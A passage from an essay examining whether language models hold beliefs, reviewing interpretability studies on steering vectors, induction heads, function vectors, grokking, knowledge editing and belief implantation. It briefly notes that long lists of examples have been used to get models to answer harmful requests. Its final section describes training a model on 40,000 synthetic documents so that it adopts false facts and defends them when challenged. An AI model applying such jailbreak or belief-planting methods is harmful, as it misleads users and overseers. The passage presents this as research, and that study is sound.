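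Diminishing returns make steering more powerful. In the bakery example, with an α of 0.5, the odds would pass even at the eighteenth example instead of the fifth. If the steering vector multiplied the prior odds by 9, they would pass even at the fifth again. The vector would therefore reduce the number of examples needed by 13, compared with two without diminishing returns.

Bigelow and colleagues fitted the equation to the model's answers at some strengths of the vector and used it to predict the answers at others. The predicted and actual probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98. The equation also predicted how many examples the model needed before the answer in character became the more probable one, with a correlation of 0.97. It worked about as well for a Gemma model and for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, which needed only a few examples, and slightly less well for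 a Qwen model.

Because the terms add up, a model can change its behaviour abruptly. If steering has already brought it close to even odds of adopting a character, a few more examples can tip it into doing so. This matters in practice because people have used long lists of examples to get models to answer harmful requests.

The equation describes averages over many questions. It failed when the steering vector was too strong, because the model's answers then fell to chance whatever the prompt contained. In one small model, phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect.

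Even within those limits, a good fit doesn't establish that the vector changes a prior. Anything that adds a constant to the log odds would fit equally well. For example, the vector might make the model more willing to give callous answers, whatever it has inferred from the examples. One could tell these explanations apart by asking the steered model a quite different question, such as what the person who gave the earlier answers would do with a lost wallet.

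### Probabilities inside a network

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for the probabilities themselves inside small transformers. They trained the transformers on sequences from hidden Markov processes, which move between hidden states and emit a symbol at each step. An observer sees only the symbols. Because the researchers chose the processes, they could calculate exactly what probabilities an ideal observer would assign to the hidden states.

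One of their examples is a process that emits a 0, then a 1, then a 0 or 1 at random, and repeats. An observer who starts reading at an arbitrary point should give each stage a probability of one third. Suppose the first digit is a 1. The fixed 1 stage always produces a 1 and the random stage does so half the time, so the digit is twice as likely to have come from the fixed stage. The random digit is therefore due next with a probability of two thirds. If the second digit is also a 1, it must be the random one, because the only alternative was a 0, and the observer then knows exactly where the process is.

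An ideal observer has to remember more than the probabilities for the next digit. The next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 both at the start and after the observer has read "10". But if that digit is a 0, the probability that a 1 follows is two thirds in the first case and 100% in the second.

The main experiment used a process with three hidden states and three symbols. An observer's probabilities for the three states can be plotted as a point in a triangle, and for this process the points form a fractal. Shai and colleagues found a linear map from the network's activations to the triangle that closely reproduced the fractal. The map still worked for the other inputs when they fitted it to a fifth of them. When they shuffled which point belonged to which input, the map put all the inputs at the centre of the triangle.

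They also trained a network on a process in which many different situations call for the same next-symbol prediction. Distances between the network's internal states closely matched distances between the ideal observer's probabilities (R² = 0.95), but matched differences in the next-symbol prediction much less well (R² = 0.31). So the network had kept information that would only become useful later. This information was spread across the layers, none of which contained all of it.

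Shai and colleagues call an observer's probabilities a "belief state", and Bigelow and colleagues write about a model's belief in a concept. Both use "belief" to mean a probability distribution over a fixed set of possibilities, which is much narrower than a propositional attitude. A spam filter that gives a message a 90 per cent chance of being spam has a belief in this sense. It can have one without having desires, drawing conclusions about other subjects, or distinguishing believing something from supposing it.

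A probe can find information that a network doesn't use, and Shai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether the network updates the probabilities it represents. They also mention a hand-built transformer that solves one of their tasks perfectly without storing the probabilities in a linear form.

*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis et al., 2026) tests use in a full-sized language model, Gemma 2 9B. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user preferred. It has to infer how much the user cares about price, duration, departure time and number of stops. The paper compares a version trained on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant with a version trained on the users' actual choices.

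The Bayes-trained version matched the ideal assistant's choice 84 per cent of the time and the choice-trained version 69 per cent, while the original model was close to chance. The Bayes-trained version's mistakes were also more reasonable. When it was wrong, it gave an average probability of 52 per cent to the ideal assistant's second choice and 17 per cent to its last choice.

Probes recovered the ideal assistant's probabilities from the middle layers of both versions, more accurately in the Bayes-trained one. When Tsvilodub and colleagues inserted a different prior about the user into the Bayes-trained version, its recommendations shifted somewhat, though no single layer or position in the text accounted for the whole effect. The choice-trained version seems to have encoded more information about the user than it used. Giving it the Bayes-trained version's internal estimates improved its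 recommendations, but not to the Bayes-trained version's level.

The inserted state had roughly the effects that the functional explanation predicts, which is better evidence for that explanation than a good fit to behaviour or a successful probe. However, the model had been specially trained to imitate Bayesian choices.

### Heads that copy

A mechanistic explanation has to show how information gets from the examples to the answer. The best-understood mechanism is the induction head, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. Suppose a price list reads "rye 4, spelt 6, oat 5" and the word "rye" comes up again further down. Two heads in different layers together lead the model to continue with "4":

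1. At the "4", a head in an earlier layer attends to the token just before it and copies information about that token. The running vector at "4" now carries the mark "preceded by rye".
2. At the second "rye", the induction head, which is in a later layer, forms a query that matches this mark, so it attends to the "4".
3. The induction head copies "4" to the current position, which raises its score as the next token.

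This is a simple case of the lookback that Prakash and colleagues found in Llama. The mark is the address, the second "rye" supplies the pointer, and "4" is the payload.

Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads might account for most of transformers' learning from context. In small models with only attention heads, removing induction heads greatly reduced this learning. For larger models, their evidence was mostly that the heads and the ability to learn from context appeared at the same time in training. Some heads in larger models also match words by meaning, such as a word and its translation.

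Literal copying couldn't produce the answer about Marie Curie, because "Polish" doesn't appear earlier in the prompt. The model needs something that represents the task itself and can be applied to a new name.

### Vectors that carry a task

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) found a state of this kind. They gave models lists of examples for simple tasks, such as giving the opposite of a word. In some lists, they scrambled the answers so the examples no longer showed the task. To find which attention heads carried information about the task, they ran the models on the scrambled lists, replaced one head's output at a time with its average output on intact lists, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

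Only a small share of the heads had much effect. Todd and colleagues added up these heads' average outputs for a task and called the sum the task's function vector. When they added the vector for opposites to the activations of a model that had been given no examples, the model tended to give the opposite of the word it received. In GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, adding function vectors raised average accuracy on six tasks from about 5% to more than 50%.

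A function vector is a mechanistic finding, but it also has a clear functional role. The examples in the prompt produce it, and it combines with the word being asked about to produce the answer. This makes it a plausible candidate for what Xie and colleagues call the inferred concept. It is less clear whether the vector also represents a probability. If it grew stronger with each example as Bayes' rule requires, it would support the Bayesian explanation much more than if it only indicated the most likely task.

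Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared the two mechanisms in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* They removed heads from 12 models with up to seven billion parameters and tested how well each model still learned tasks from examples. Removing the heads that produce function vectors impaired this learning much more than removing induction heads, especially in the larger models. Some heads belong to both groups, and when Yin and Steinhardt left those in place, removing the other induction heads had little effect.

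This conflicts less with the earlier work than it seems to. Olsson and colleagues measured learning by how much better a model predicts a token late in a text than one near the beginning. Copying names and phrases improves the later predictions even when the text contains no task. Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads had worked as induction heads earlier in training, which suggests that copying may be a step towards the more general mechanism. Today's leading models are far larger than any of the 12 models studied, so the relative importance of the two mechanisms may differ in them.

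### Departures from Bayes' rule

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) presents a test that a model should pass if it updated exactly as a Bayesian would. The test applies when the order of the data doesn't matter, as with tosses of a bent coin. Imagining more tosses provides no new information about the coin, so it shouldn't change the prediction on average.

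Suppose every bias was equally probable at first and three out of four tosses have come up heads. The probability of heads on the next toss is then 2/3. After an imagined head it would be 5/7, and after an imagined tail it would be 4/7. Weighted by how probable each is, these average out at the original figure:

2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7 = 2/3

Falck and colleagues tested whether models up to GPT-4 learn from a prompt in a Bayesian way. The models continued lists of simple data, so their later predictions depended on results they had generated themselves. After 50 coin tosses, most models passed the test over the next 25 tosses, but deviations were more common over the next 100. Most models failed even in short runs with numbers drawn from a bell curve, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on artificial patient records. They conclude that learning from a prompt isn't Bayesian. Filbry and colleagues cite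 other departures from Bayesian learning, including models that weight evidence by its position in the prompt and models that are Bayesian only on average over different orders of the evidence.

These models are old, but such a failure would be hard to interpret in a new one too. The digits in a prompt might record coin tosses, but they might also come from a puzzle or a computer log, where order matters. An ideal predictor of text would allow for these possibilities, so it could also fail the test. Failure counts against the claim that the model treats the digits as tosses of a single coin, but the model could still be updating over a wider set of hypotheses.

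In one sense, no test could rule out the Bayesian explanation. A language model assigns a probability to every text, and its probability for the next token is the probability of the longer text divided by that of the shorter one. It therefore follows the rule for conditional probability whatever it predicts. The explanation can be tested only if someone specifies the hypotheses and how strongly each example should favour them. Bigelow and colleagues specified both, but they had to discount later examples, which strict Bayesian updating on independent evidence wouldn't do.

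### What each explanation predicts

LSTMs have no attention heads and so can't have induction heads, but they learned from examples in Xie and colleagues' experiments. Quite different mechanisms can therefore produce roughly the same updating. A single model may also combine several. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that language models run simple heuristics and more sophisticated mechanisms in parallel. If so, one would expect their combined effect to resemble Bayes' rule without matching it exactly. (Which mechanisms a network ends up with depends on its training.)

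The Bayesian explanation makes predictions that don't follow from a list of attention heads. An example that is equally probable whether or not the labels are swapped should leave the answer unchanged, however prominent it is. One review that is nine times as probable if the labels are swapped should affect the answer as much as two reviews that are each three times as probable. A model should also need more examples to accept an unusual labelling than a common one. These predictions don't depend on how the network works, so they should hold for LSTMs as well.

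The mechanistic explanation predicts the effects of removing or transplanting parts of a model. A model without its function-vector heads should struggle to learn a task from examples but still answer many ordinary questions. Adding the right function vector should make a model perform the task even if it has seen no evidence for it. The mechanism also suggests which mistakes to expect. If the price list is followed by a note that all prices have doubled, an induction head will still push the model towards "4" for rye, although anyone who took the note into account would answer "8".

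When Bigelow and colleagues scaled steering vectors to the same length, those computed from prompts with several examples had less effect than those computed from a single question. The researchers can't yet explain why. This result counts against the simplest way to combine the explanations, which is that examples push a model's activations along the same direction as a steering vector.

A better way to connect the two would be to remove function-vector heads and refit Bigelow and colleagues' equation. If these heads carry the evidence, γ should fall and b should stay the same. The model would answer as before when the prompt contained no examples, and steering would still shift its answers by the same amount, but the model would need more examples to change its behaviour. In the bakery case, if each example multiplied the odds by √3 instead of 3, the odds would pass even at the ninth example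 instead of the fifth. If b changed instead, the heads would be helping to set the model's prior. If every term in the equation changed, prior and evidence would still usefully describe the model's behaviour, but they wouldn't correspond to separate parts of its mechanism.

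## How can learning during training be explained?

Training produces the attention heads that let a model learn from its prompt. We can explain what training does to a network by naming what the network learned or by describing how its weights changed.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer on sums. Saying that the network "learned to add" explains why it can answer sums that were not in its training data, because it attributes a general ability to the network and not just memorized answers. But it doesn't explain how the network adds or when it began to. A complete record of the weights during training would leave no question open, but it would be almost useless. The network has more than 200,000 weights and training adjusted them 40,000 times, so the record would list over eight billion small changes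 without showing which ones mattered.

One can also describe the training procedure in more or less detail. Geiger and colleagues point out that "gradient descent" names a learning algorithm that people can implement in many ways. One version, Adam, specifies how to adjust the weights at each step, and a program that runs Adam must also specify numbers such as the learning rate. None of these descriptions is specific to addition, since the same procedure could have trained the network on another task.

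### Adding on a clock face

Three hours after 10 o'clock it is 1 o'clock, because a clock starts again after 12. Mathematicians call this addition modulo 12. Nanda and colleagues trained a network to add modulo 113, as if on a clock with hours numbered from 0 to 112, so 100 + 30 makes 17. They used 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers for training and the rest for testing.

The network soon got every training pair right, but it kept doing badly on the test pairs for thousands of passes through the training data. At around the 10,000th pass, its accuracy on the test pairs rose to almost 100 per cent. Researchers call such a delayed jump grokking. According to Beckmann and Queloz, someone discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday.

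Nanda and colleagues worked out how the finished network adds. The method is easiest to follow on an ordinary clock, with angles measured from 12:

1. **Place the numbers on a circle.** The network represents each number by the cosine and sine of its angle. For example, 10 is at 300 degrees, which gives (0.5, −0.87), and 3 is at 90 degrees, which gives (0, 1).
2. **Add the angles.** The network combines the four values using the identities cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y. Here they give 0.87 and 0.5, the point at 30 degrees, which is 1 o'clock.
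3. **Compare the possible answers.** Each answer's score is the cosine of the angle between it and this point. The score is 1 for 1 o'clock, 0.87 for 2 o'clock and −1 for 7 o'clock.

On a clock with 113 hours, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998, so a little noise could change the result. The network avoids this by using five circles. On circle k, neighbouring numbers are k × 360/113 degrees apart, where k is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52. Leaving aside the slightly different weights that the network gives to the circles, an answer c scores

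Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), summed over the five values of k.

For 100 + 30, the right answer, 17, scores 5 because all five cosines are 1. The next number, 18, scores about −2. The number 25 is next to 17 on circle 14 and scores 0.998 there, but its total over the five circles is only 1.4.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing parts of the network's output scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies raised the network's error considerably, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70 per cent. The network evidently relies on these circles, and the rest of its output is mostly noise.

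### What happens before the jump

Because Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies the finished network used, they could go back to earlier versions and measure how much each one relied on them. They calculated the error that remained when they kept only the five frequencies, and the error on training pairs when they removed the five and kept everything else. They found three phases:

| Phase | Passes through the data | Error on training pairs | Error on test pairs | Error with only the five frequencies | Training error without them |
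|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Low | High | Begins to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

During circuit formation, the network still answers the training pairs correctly, but its answers come to depend on the circles instead of memorised results. The circuit therefore forms before the jump. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the delay to the memorised solution, which adds so much noise on new pairs that the circuit can't yet determine the answer.

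The change depends on weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. With the settings that Nanda and colleagues used, it shrinks each weight by 0.1% per step, so a weight that no longer helped to reduce the error would halve in about 700 steps. Weight decay favours the circuit because the circuit needs smaller weights than the memorised answers do. These networks never generalised without weight decay or some similar pressure. The delay before they generalised disappeared when there were enough training pairs.

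Someone who recorded only the network's accuracy would conclude that it learned to add at about the 10,000th pass, when most of the learning was already done. A better behavioural study would have detected some of this earlier learning. Nanda and colleagues calculated both measures from the network's output scores, so in principle an observer could do the same without looking inside. But she would need the scores for every pair and a reason to look for these five frequencies. Nanda and colleagues took those frequencies from the finished network, so the measures could not have predicted the jump. The sum of the squared weights is an internal measure that can be calculated without the finished network. It fell smoothly throughout circuit formation, but it does not show what the network is learning.

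*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) presents this case as evidence that interpretability can explain how networks learn algorithms as well as how they run them. The case is also relevant to behavioural tests of belief. For 8,000 passes, the network's answers to familiar questions stayed the same while their cause was changing, so a test of only familiar questions could not have detected the change.

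### The clock and the pizza

Another network might add differently. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers to add modulo 59. Some used the method above, called the clock. Others used a method called the pizza, especially when the researchers fixed the attention heads to give every position the same weight.

A pizza network also places the two numbers on a circle, but then takes the point halfway between them. On a 12-hour clock, the point halfway between 10 and 3 is at 15 degrees, about a quarter of the way from the centre to the rim. The point halfway between 11 and 2 is also at 15 degrees but further out, and the point halfway between 6 and 7 is opposite, at 195 degrees. All three pairs add up to 1 on the clock, and all three points are on one line through the centre. Each possible sum has its own line, so the network can find the answer by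 finding the line nearest the point, as if the lines divided a pizza into slices.

The two methods need different operations. To add angles, the clock has to multiply values that come from the two numbers, and attention can do this. The pizza needs only absolute values, so that opposite sides of the centre count as the same, and the small network in each layer can easily compute those. The output scores differ as well. If w is the angle between neighbouring numbers, they are

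clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the distance of the halfway point from the centre. It is 0.26 for 10 and 3 and 0.71 for 11 and 2, so a pizza network's output is less decisive for the first pair. If the two numbers are opposite each other, such as 10 and 4, the factor is zero and the network can't use the circle to find the answer.

Zhong and colleagues used these differences to tell the networks apart. Since a pizza network uses only the halfway point, a small change to either number's position should affect the scores in the same way. On a measure of this symmetry, a typical pizza network reached 99 per cent and a typical clock network 33 per cent. They also cut each network down to its three main circles. The clock network still answered every sum correctly, but the pizza network's accuracy fell to 91 per cent. With a single circle,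 the pizza network's accuracy fell to 33 per cent, and its errors occurred when the two numbers were particular distances apart.

They then varied how much of the normal attention each network kept. Below a certain threshold, most networks with clean circles used the pizza method, and above it most used the clock method. This threshold was higher for wider networks. Only about a third of the one-layer networks had clean circles, so there are probably other methods too.

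### One algorithm or two?

This appears to be a case of multiple realisation, since two mechanisms produce the same sums. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that the two mechanisms share an algorithm, which resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem. To illustrate the theorem, suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is on both lists.

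Each circle narrows down the answer in a similar way. Because 113 is prime, it has no factors that would give exact lists. A unit that responds to 17 on circle 14 also responds to its neighbours, 9 and 25, but the other circles rule these out. McCracken and colleagues found units of this kind in the first layer of every type of network they trained. They also predicted that the number of circles would grow with the logarithm of the modulus, and it did. When they used 66 as the modulus, which does have factors, the networks tended to use circles that give exact lists.

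McCracken and colleagues call this an abstract algorithm, a template that leaves some steps open. For example, one standard way to search a road network is to visit every town one road away, then every town two roads away, and so on. Programmers can use this method while keeping track of the towns in different ways. On this view, clocks and pizzas are different circuits that fit the same template.

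Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and deny that the clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, occurs naturally. They took one clock network and one pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published and examined the input to the units for a single circle. In both networks it formed a flat disc, as the pizza method predicts. But on the measure of symmetry, the two kinds of network still differ by a statistical distance of 0.78, over half the largest distance between any two architectures they compared. A few units in the networks with normal attention also respond to the sum itself, as the clock requires. The evidence therefore supports a large overlap between the two methods better than identity.

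Whether the networks use one algorithm or two depends on which variables the description includes. With a single variable for the sum, an alignment map could treat every point on one of the pizza's lines as the same value, and one high-level model should then fit both networks. With a second variable for the distance between the two numbers, the model would fit a pizza but not an ideal clock. Neither description is wrong. The first is enough to explain how the networks answer new sums, but predicting which sums will fail when a circle is missing requires the second. Even the most abstract description is informative, because it doesn't fit a network that has only memorised its training pairs.

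A poor choice of variables can also hide an algorithm. Networks that multiply modulo a prime seemed to use almost every frequency, and researchers took this to mean that the networks' method was more complicated. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reorders the numbers as successive powers of one of them. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Since 2 is the second power and 6 is the third, their product is the fifth, which is 5, and 2 × 6 = 12 does leave 5 when divided by 7. Multiplying the numbers therefore amounts to adding their exponents, and in this order the network uses only a few frequencies. The Othello network likewise looked untidy until researchers described it in terms of "mine" and "theirs".

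### A trade-off between fit and simplicity

None of this explains why training favours a general method over memorised answers. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) address this question by asking what an ideal learner with limited resources would do with the same data.

In one of Wurgaft and colleagues' three tasks, a small transformer predicts the next ball drawn from an urn, given the previous draws. It is trained on a fixed set of urns. Suppose there are only two, one with 90 per cent red balls and one with 20 per cent, and the network is then given 100 draws from a new urn, 60 of them red. A learner that has memorised the two urns will treat the new urn as almost certainly the first and predict red with a probability of 90 per cent. A learner that assumes any mixture is possible will rely on the count and predict red with a probability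 of about 60 per cent. Wurgaft and colleagues call these the memorising and generalising predictors. Both follow Bayes' rule, but they start from different assumptions about which urns exist.

The transformers' predictions were usually close to those of one predictor or the other. With more urns in training, they tended to generalise. With a moderate number, they generalised first and memorised later. Wurgaft and colleagues explain both patterns by a trade-off, which in outline is

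log(odds of memorising) = advantage in fit − extra complexity

Memorising predicts the training data better, and evidence for this accumulates during training. But memorising requires a list of urns, which is more complex than a rule for counting balls, and Wurgaft and colleagues assume that networks have a bias towards simplicity. Early in training, the network generalises because there is too little evidence to outweigh the extra complexity of memorising. At any stage, its predictions are an average of the two predictors' predictions, weighted by the odds that follow from the evidence and the simplicity bias.

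In a simplified version, memorising gains the same small advantage, F, at every step and has a fixed penalty, C, so the network switches to memorising after C/F steps. If doubling the number of urns doubles C and halves F, the switch takes four times as long. Wurgaft and colleagues did find that the time to the switch grows more than in proportion to the number of tasks. Their full equation has three adjustable parameters, which they fitted in some conditions. They report that the equation predicted the transformers' outputs almost perfectly throughout training, both in those conditions and in others, without using the weights.

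These transformers went from generalising to memorising, whereas Nanda and colleagues' network did the reverse. The trade-off can explain where each ended up. An urn learner that knows the training urns will always predict them better than one that doesn't, so its advantage keeps growing. In the addition task, both solutions get every training pair right, so memorising has no lasting advantage in fit and the trade-off favours the simpler solution. Beckmann and Queloz note that networks usually become less complex when they grok. But the trade-off alone doesn't explain why the addition network memorised first, since the general method was always simpler. The likely reason is that gradient descent reaches the memorised solution sooner, which depends on the training process rather than on what an ideal learner would prefer.

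Like Xie and colleagues' theorem, this explanation belongs at Marr's top level. Wurgaft and colleagues chose the two strategies in advance, and the equation's success doesn't show that a transformer contains two predictors and something that weighs them.

### What triggers an answer and what shaped the network

*Explaining Behavior* (Dretske, 1988) distinguishes triggering causes from structuring causes. Suppose a bell rings when a customer opens a shop door. Opening the door is the triggering cause, which makes the bell ring at that moment. The structuring cause is the work of the electrician who connected the door to the bell, which explains why opening the door rings a bell rather than, say, switching on a light.

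In the addition network, the numbers 100 and 30 are the triggering cause of the answer 17, and training is the structuring cause. The account of circles and angles explains how the numbers lead to the answer. The three phases and the trade-off explain why the network came to work that way. "It learned to add" is mainly a claim about the structuring cause, although people often use it to explain a single answer.

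Dretske used the distinction to explain how a belief's content could matter to behaviour. Suppose a dog learns to run to the kitchen when it hears a tin being opened. The sound produces a state in the dog's brain that now makes the dog run. The state came to have this effect because it indicated food. It therefore has the function of indicating food, and the dog is mistaken if the tin contains paint.

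Beckmann and Queloz, drawing on work by Mollo and Millière, apply a similar idea to language models. Training is a form of selection because it keeps the internal states that help reduce errors and weakens others, and selection can give a state a function. This would meet Harding's third condition, that a representation can be mistaken.

It is hard to establish which function training gave a state. One example is the direction in Gemma that reversed during the conversation about chakras. If training connected that direction to the model's answers because the direction tracked truth, Gemma was misrepresenting chakras. But if training connected them because the direction tracked what the current speaker would assert, the direction was performing its function correctly. Probing can't show which of these happened, because what is true and what the speaker would assert coincide in most of the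 training text.

The addition network shows how easily one can get such a history wrong. The circuit replaced the memorised answers because it needed smaller weights, not because it gave the right sums, since the memorised answers were also right for every training pair. The network got no feedback on test pairs, so its success on new sums was, in a sense, a by-product. A state in a language model might likewise track truth well because doing so was an efficient way to predict text.

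One could object that a network's history makes no difference to how it works now. If a random number generator happened to produce the same weights as training did, the two networks would give the same answers and respond in the same way to every intervention. Cummins's analysis would treat them alike, which seems right for explaining their present behaviour. On Dretske's account, however, only the trained network's states would have functions, so only they could misrepresent anything. Someone who defines belief by its present causal role, as Lewis did, can ignore this difference, but then needs another explanation of what makes a state a mistake about the world and not just a cause of odd behaviour.

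Researchers can return a network to an earlier point in its training and train it again, which they can't do with a dog. For example, they could save a language model's weights shortly before a truth direction begins to affect its answers, then continue training without the texts in which truth helps to predict what comes next but the speaker's point of view doesn't. If the direction still came to affect the model's answers, its connection with truth would not be the cause.

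## When training adds a fact, does the model come to believe it?

Someone who learns that the bakery has moved to Mill Street will walk there next time, allow longer for the trip and tell a friend. If the friend insists that it hasn't moved, the person usually won't give in without a reason. Researchers can train an already trained language model on a new claim, true or false, and check whether the claim affects the model as widely. They know exactly what they added, so they can compare the model with and without it, which is much harder for facts learned in its original training.

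These tests assume that a model can gain beliefs one at a time. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued that some neural networks contain no beliefs of this kind.

### Sixteen facts in a small network

Ramsey and colleagues hold that common sense is committed to "propositional modularity", the view that beliefs are separate states, each with a content, that cause other beliefs and actions. For example, it makes sense to say that Henry woke from a nap having forgotten only that his car keys are in the refrigerator.

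It also makes sense to ask which belief a person used on a particular occasion. Suppose a butler claims that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Inspector Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs. Either belief could lead him to conclude that the butler is lying. On the common-sense view, there is a fact about whether Clouseau used his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train or both.

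Ramsey and colleagues trained a network to show what a memory without separate beliefs might look like. It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit, and it learned to classify ten statements, such as "Dogs have fur", as true and six, such as "Fish have legs", as false. It also accepted "Cats have legs" and rejected "Cats have scales", although neither was in its training. The network stores all of this information in 68 connection weights and five biases, and each answer depends on many of them at once. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the stored fact that dogs have fur helped to produce a given answer.

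They then trained a second network on the same statements plus "Fish have eggs". The weights of the two networks differ in many places, and we can't single out any part of the difference as the new fact. Both networks store the information that dogs have fur, and so could countless others, but Ramsey and colleagues think these networks share nothing that a theory of their weights could describe. In common-sense psychology, by contrast, people who believe that dogs have fur form a group to which general laws apply.

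Ramsey and colleagues conclude that if human memory works like these networks, there are no beliefs, just as there is no caloric, the fluid that scientists once thought heat consisted of. But people can be wrong about things that do exist, as Ptolemy was about the planets. Ramsey and colleagues admit that deciding whether beliefs are more like caloric or the planets is a judgement call. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* calls their argument the most widely debated one from neural networks to the claim that beliefs don't exist.

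One reply is that the network might store the facts separately in a way nobody has noticed. A word processor may scatter a sentence across a computer's memory, but someone who knew the addresses could still delete that sentence alone. Ramsey and colleagues concede that finding such storage in a network would seriously undermine their argument, but they see no reason to expect it.

Another reply is that the belief is a pattern of activation. When Ramsey and colleagues' network receives "Dogs have fur", its hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12. But this pattern disappears with the next input, and people keep beliefs for years without using them. So a critic could say instead that the belief is the lasting tendency to produce the pattern, which resembles Chalmers's suggestion that weights carry dispositional beliefs. Ramsey and colleagues answer that the same weights produce all of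 the network's tendencies, so nobody can say that one was active while another was idle.

Other philosophers deny that common sense makes any claim about how beliefs are stored. Interpretationists and narrow dispositionalists can easily give this reply, because they define belief without mentioning internal parts. It is harder for anyone who follows Lewis and treats beliefs as internal causes, because Clouseau's belief about the hotel must then be able to have an effect while his belief about the train has none.

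### Editing a single fact

In 2022, Meng and colleagues tried to find where a language model stores a single fact, using a method called causal tracing. One of their examples was the location of the Eiffel Tower in GPT-J:

1. Give the model "The Eiffel Tower is in", to which it answers "Paris", and record its activations.
2. Run it again, but corrupt the activations for the tower's name so that it no longer answers "Paris".
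3. Repeat the corrupted run many times, each time restoring a different part of the recorded activations, and note which parts bring "Paris" back.

Restoring the activations at the last position just before the output recovers the answer, as expected, because the answer is already there. More interestingly, restoring certain activations in the middle layers also recovers it.

Meng and colleagues then edited the weights in one of these layers. They treated a weight matrix W as a memory that takes in a key, k, such as the vector for the Eiffel Tower, and returns a value with information about it. To make the memory return a new value, v, one can change the matrix to

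W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (k·k)

This is a simplified version, since the published method also tries to limit the effect on other common keys. Multiplying W′ by k gives v, as intended. For any other key, q, the result is

W′q = Wq + (v − Wk)(k·q) / (k·k)

The edit also changes what the memory returns for the key q, unless q is perpendicular to k, which makes k·q zero.

This matters for the argument from distributed storage, because sharing weights doesn't by itself prevent facts from being separate. If the keys are nearly perpendicular, a matrix can hold many facts in the same weights and still let someone change one with little effect on the others. A vector with thousands of entries has room for a great many such keys, but a network with four hidden units has room for hardly any.

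The edited model answered "Rome" and also advised people who wanted to see the Eiffel Tower to fly there, so the edit had at least one effect that a belief should have. But given the prompt "Rome has a tower called", the model didn't continue with "Eiffel Tower", perhaps because a prompt that starts with Rome never produces the key that the edit changed. Edits also depended on wording. For example, they affected "cheese" and its French translation, "fromage", quite separately.

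Implications caused more trouble. *ChainEdit* (2025) describes a model edited so that Alice's father is Carol. The model still names Rose as Alice's mother, although Carol's spouse is Mary. To fix this, the method looks up a rule that a father's spouse is the child's mother, queries the model for Carol's spouse and then edits Alice's mother to match. This makes the answers consistent, but an outside program draws the inference, whereas a belief should lead to it without help. The rule also has exceptions, since a father's spouse isn't always the child's mother. A one-sentence edit often leaves such matters open. For example, an edit that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome doesn't settle whether someone moved it there or built it there.

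Edited models also seem to keep the facts that the edits were meant to replace. According to *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026), edits suppress the original facts without erasing them, by making the model attend too strongly to certain information. Switching off a small set of weights, chosen using a few edits, recovered the original answers for other edited facts too. A person who came to believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome would normally stop believing that it's in Paris.

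Newer methods may do better. *ACE* (2025) tested edits on questions that require an intermediate step, such as working out which sport someone plays. When the researchers disabled the last part of an edit, the model lost the final answer but still represented the correct sport, so the edit had changed the reasoning and not just the final answer. However, several studies cited in *COMPKE* (2025) found that edits can also damage unrelated facts and reasoning abilities.

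### Training on documents that assume the fact

People rarely learn a fact from a single isolated sentence. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used a method that gives a model much more context. To make Llama 3.3 70B believe that bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, they wrote a description of a world where this is true, including reasons and consequences. Another model used the description to write 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages. The researchers then trained Llama on these documents together with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

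They did this for 24 false facts and compared the result with two other methods. One was AlphaEdit, a later relative of Meng and colleagues' technique. The other left the weights unchanged and used the best of 20 persuasive prompts for each fact.

Slocum and colleagues measured how widely models applied each fact by giving them three kinds of task that depended on it indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven, describing safety rules for a commercial kitchen or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Models trained on the documents and models given the persuasive prompt generally used the false fact in all three. AlphaEdit did badly, often planting only one aspect of a fact.

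Slocum and colleagues tested whether the models would keep the false fact when challenged. They told the models that someone had just trained them on something false and that they should answer from first principles, asked them to find the errors in a text that assumed the fact, and had a second model argue against it over four turns. Models given the fact in a prompt often gave it up, but models trained on documents mostly kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the second model that it was true.

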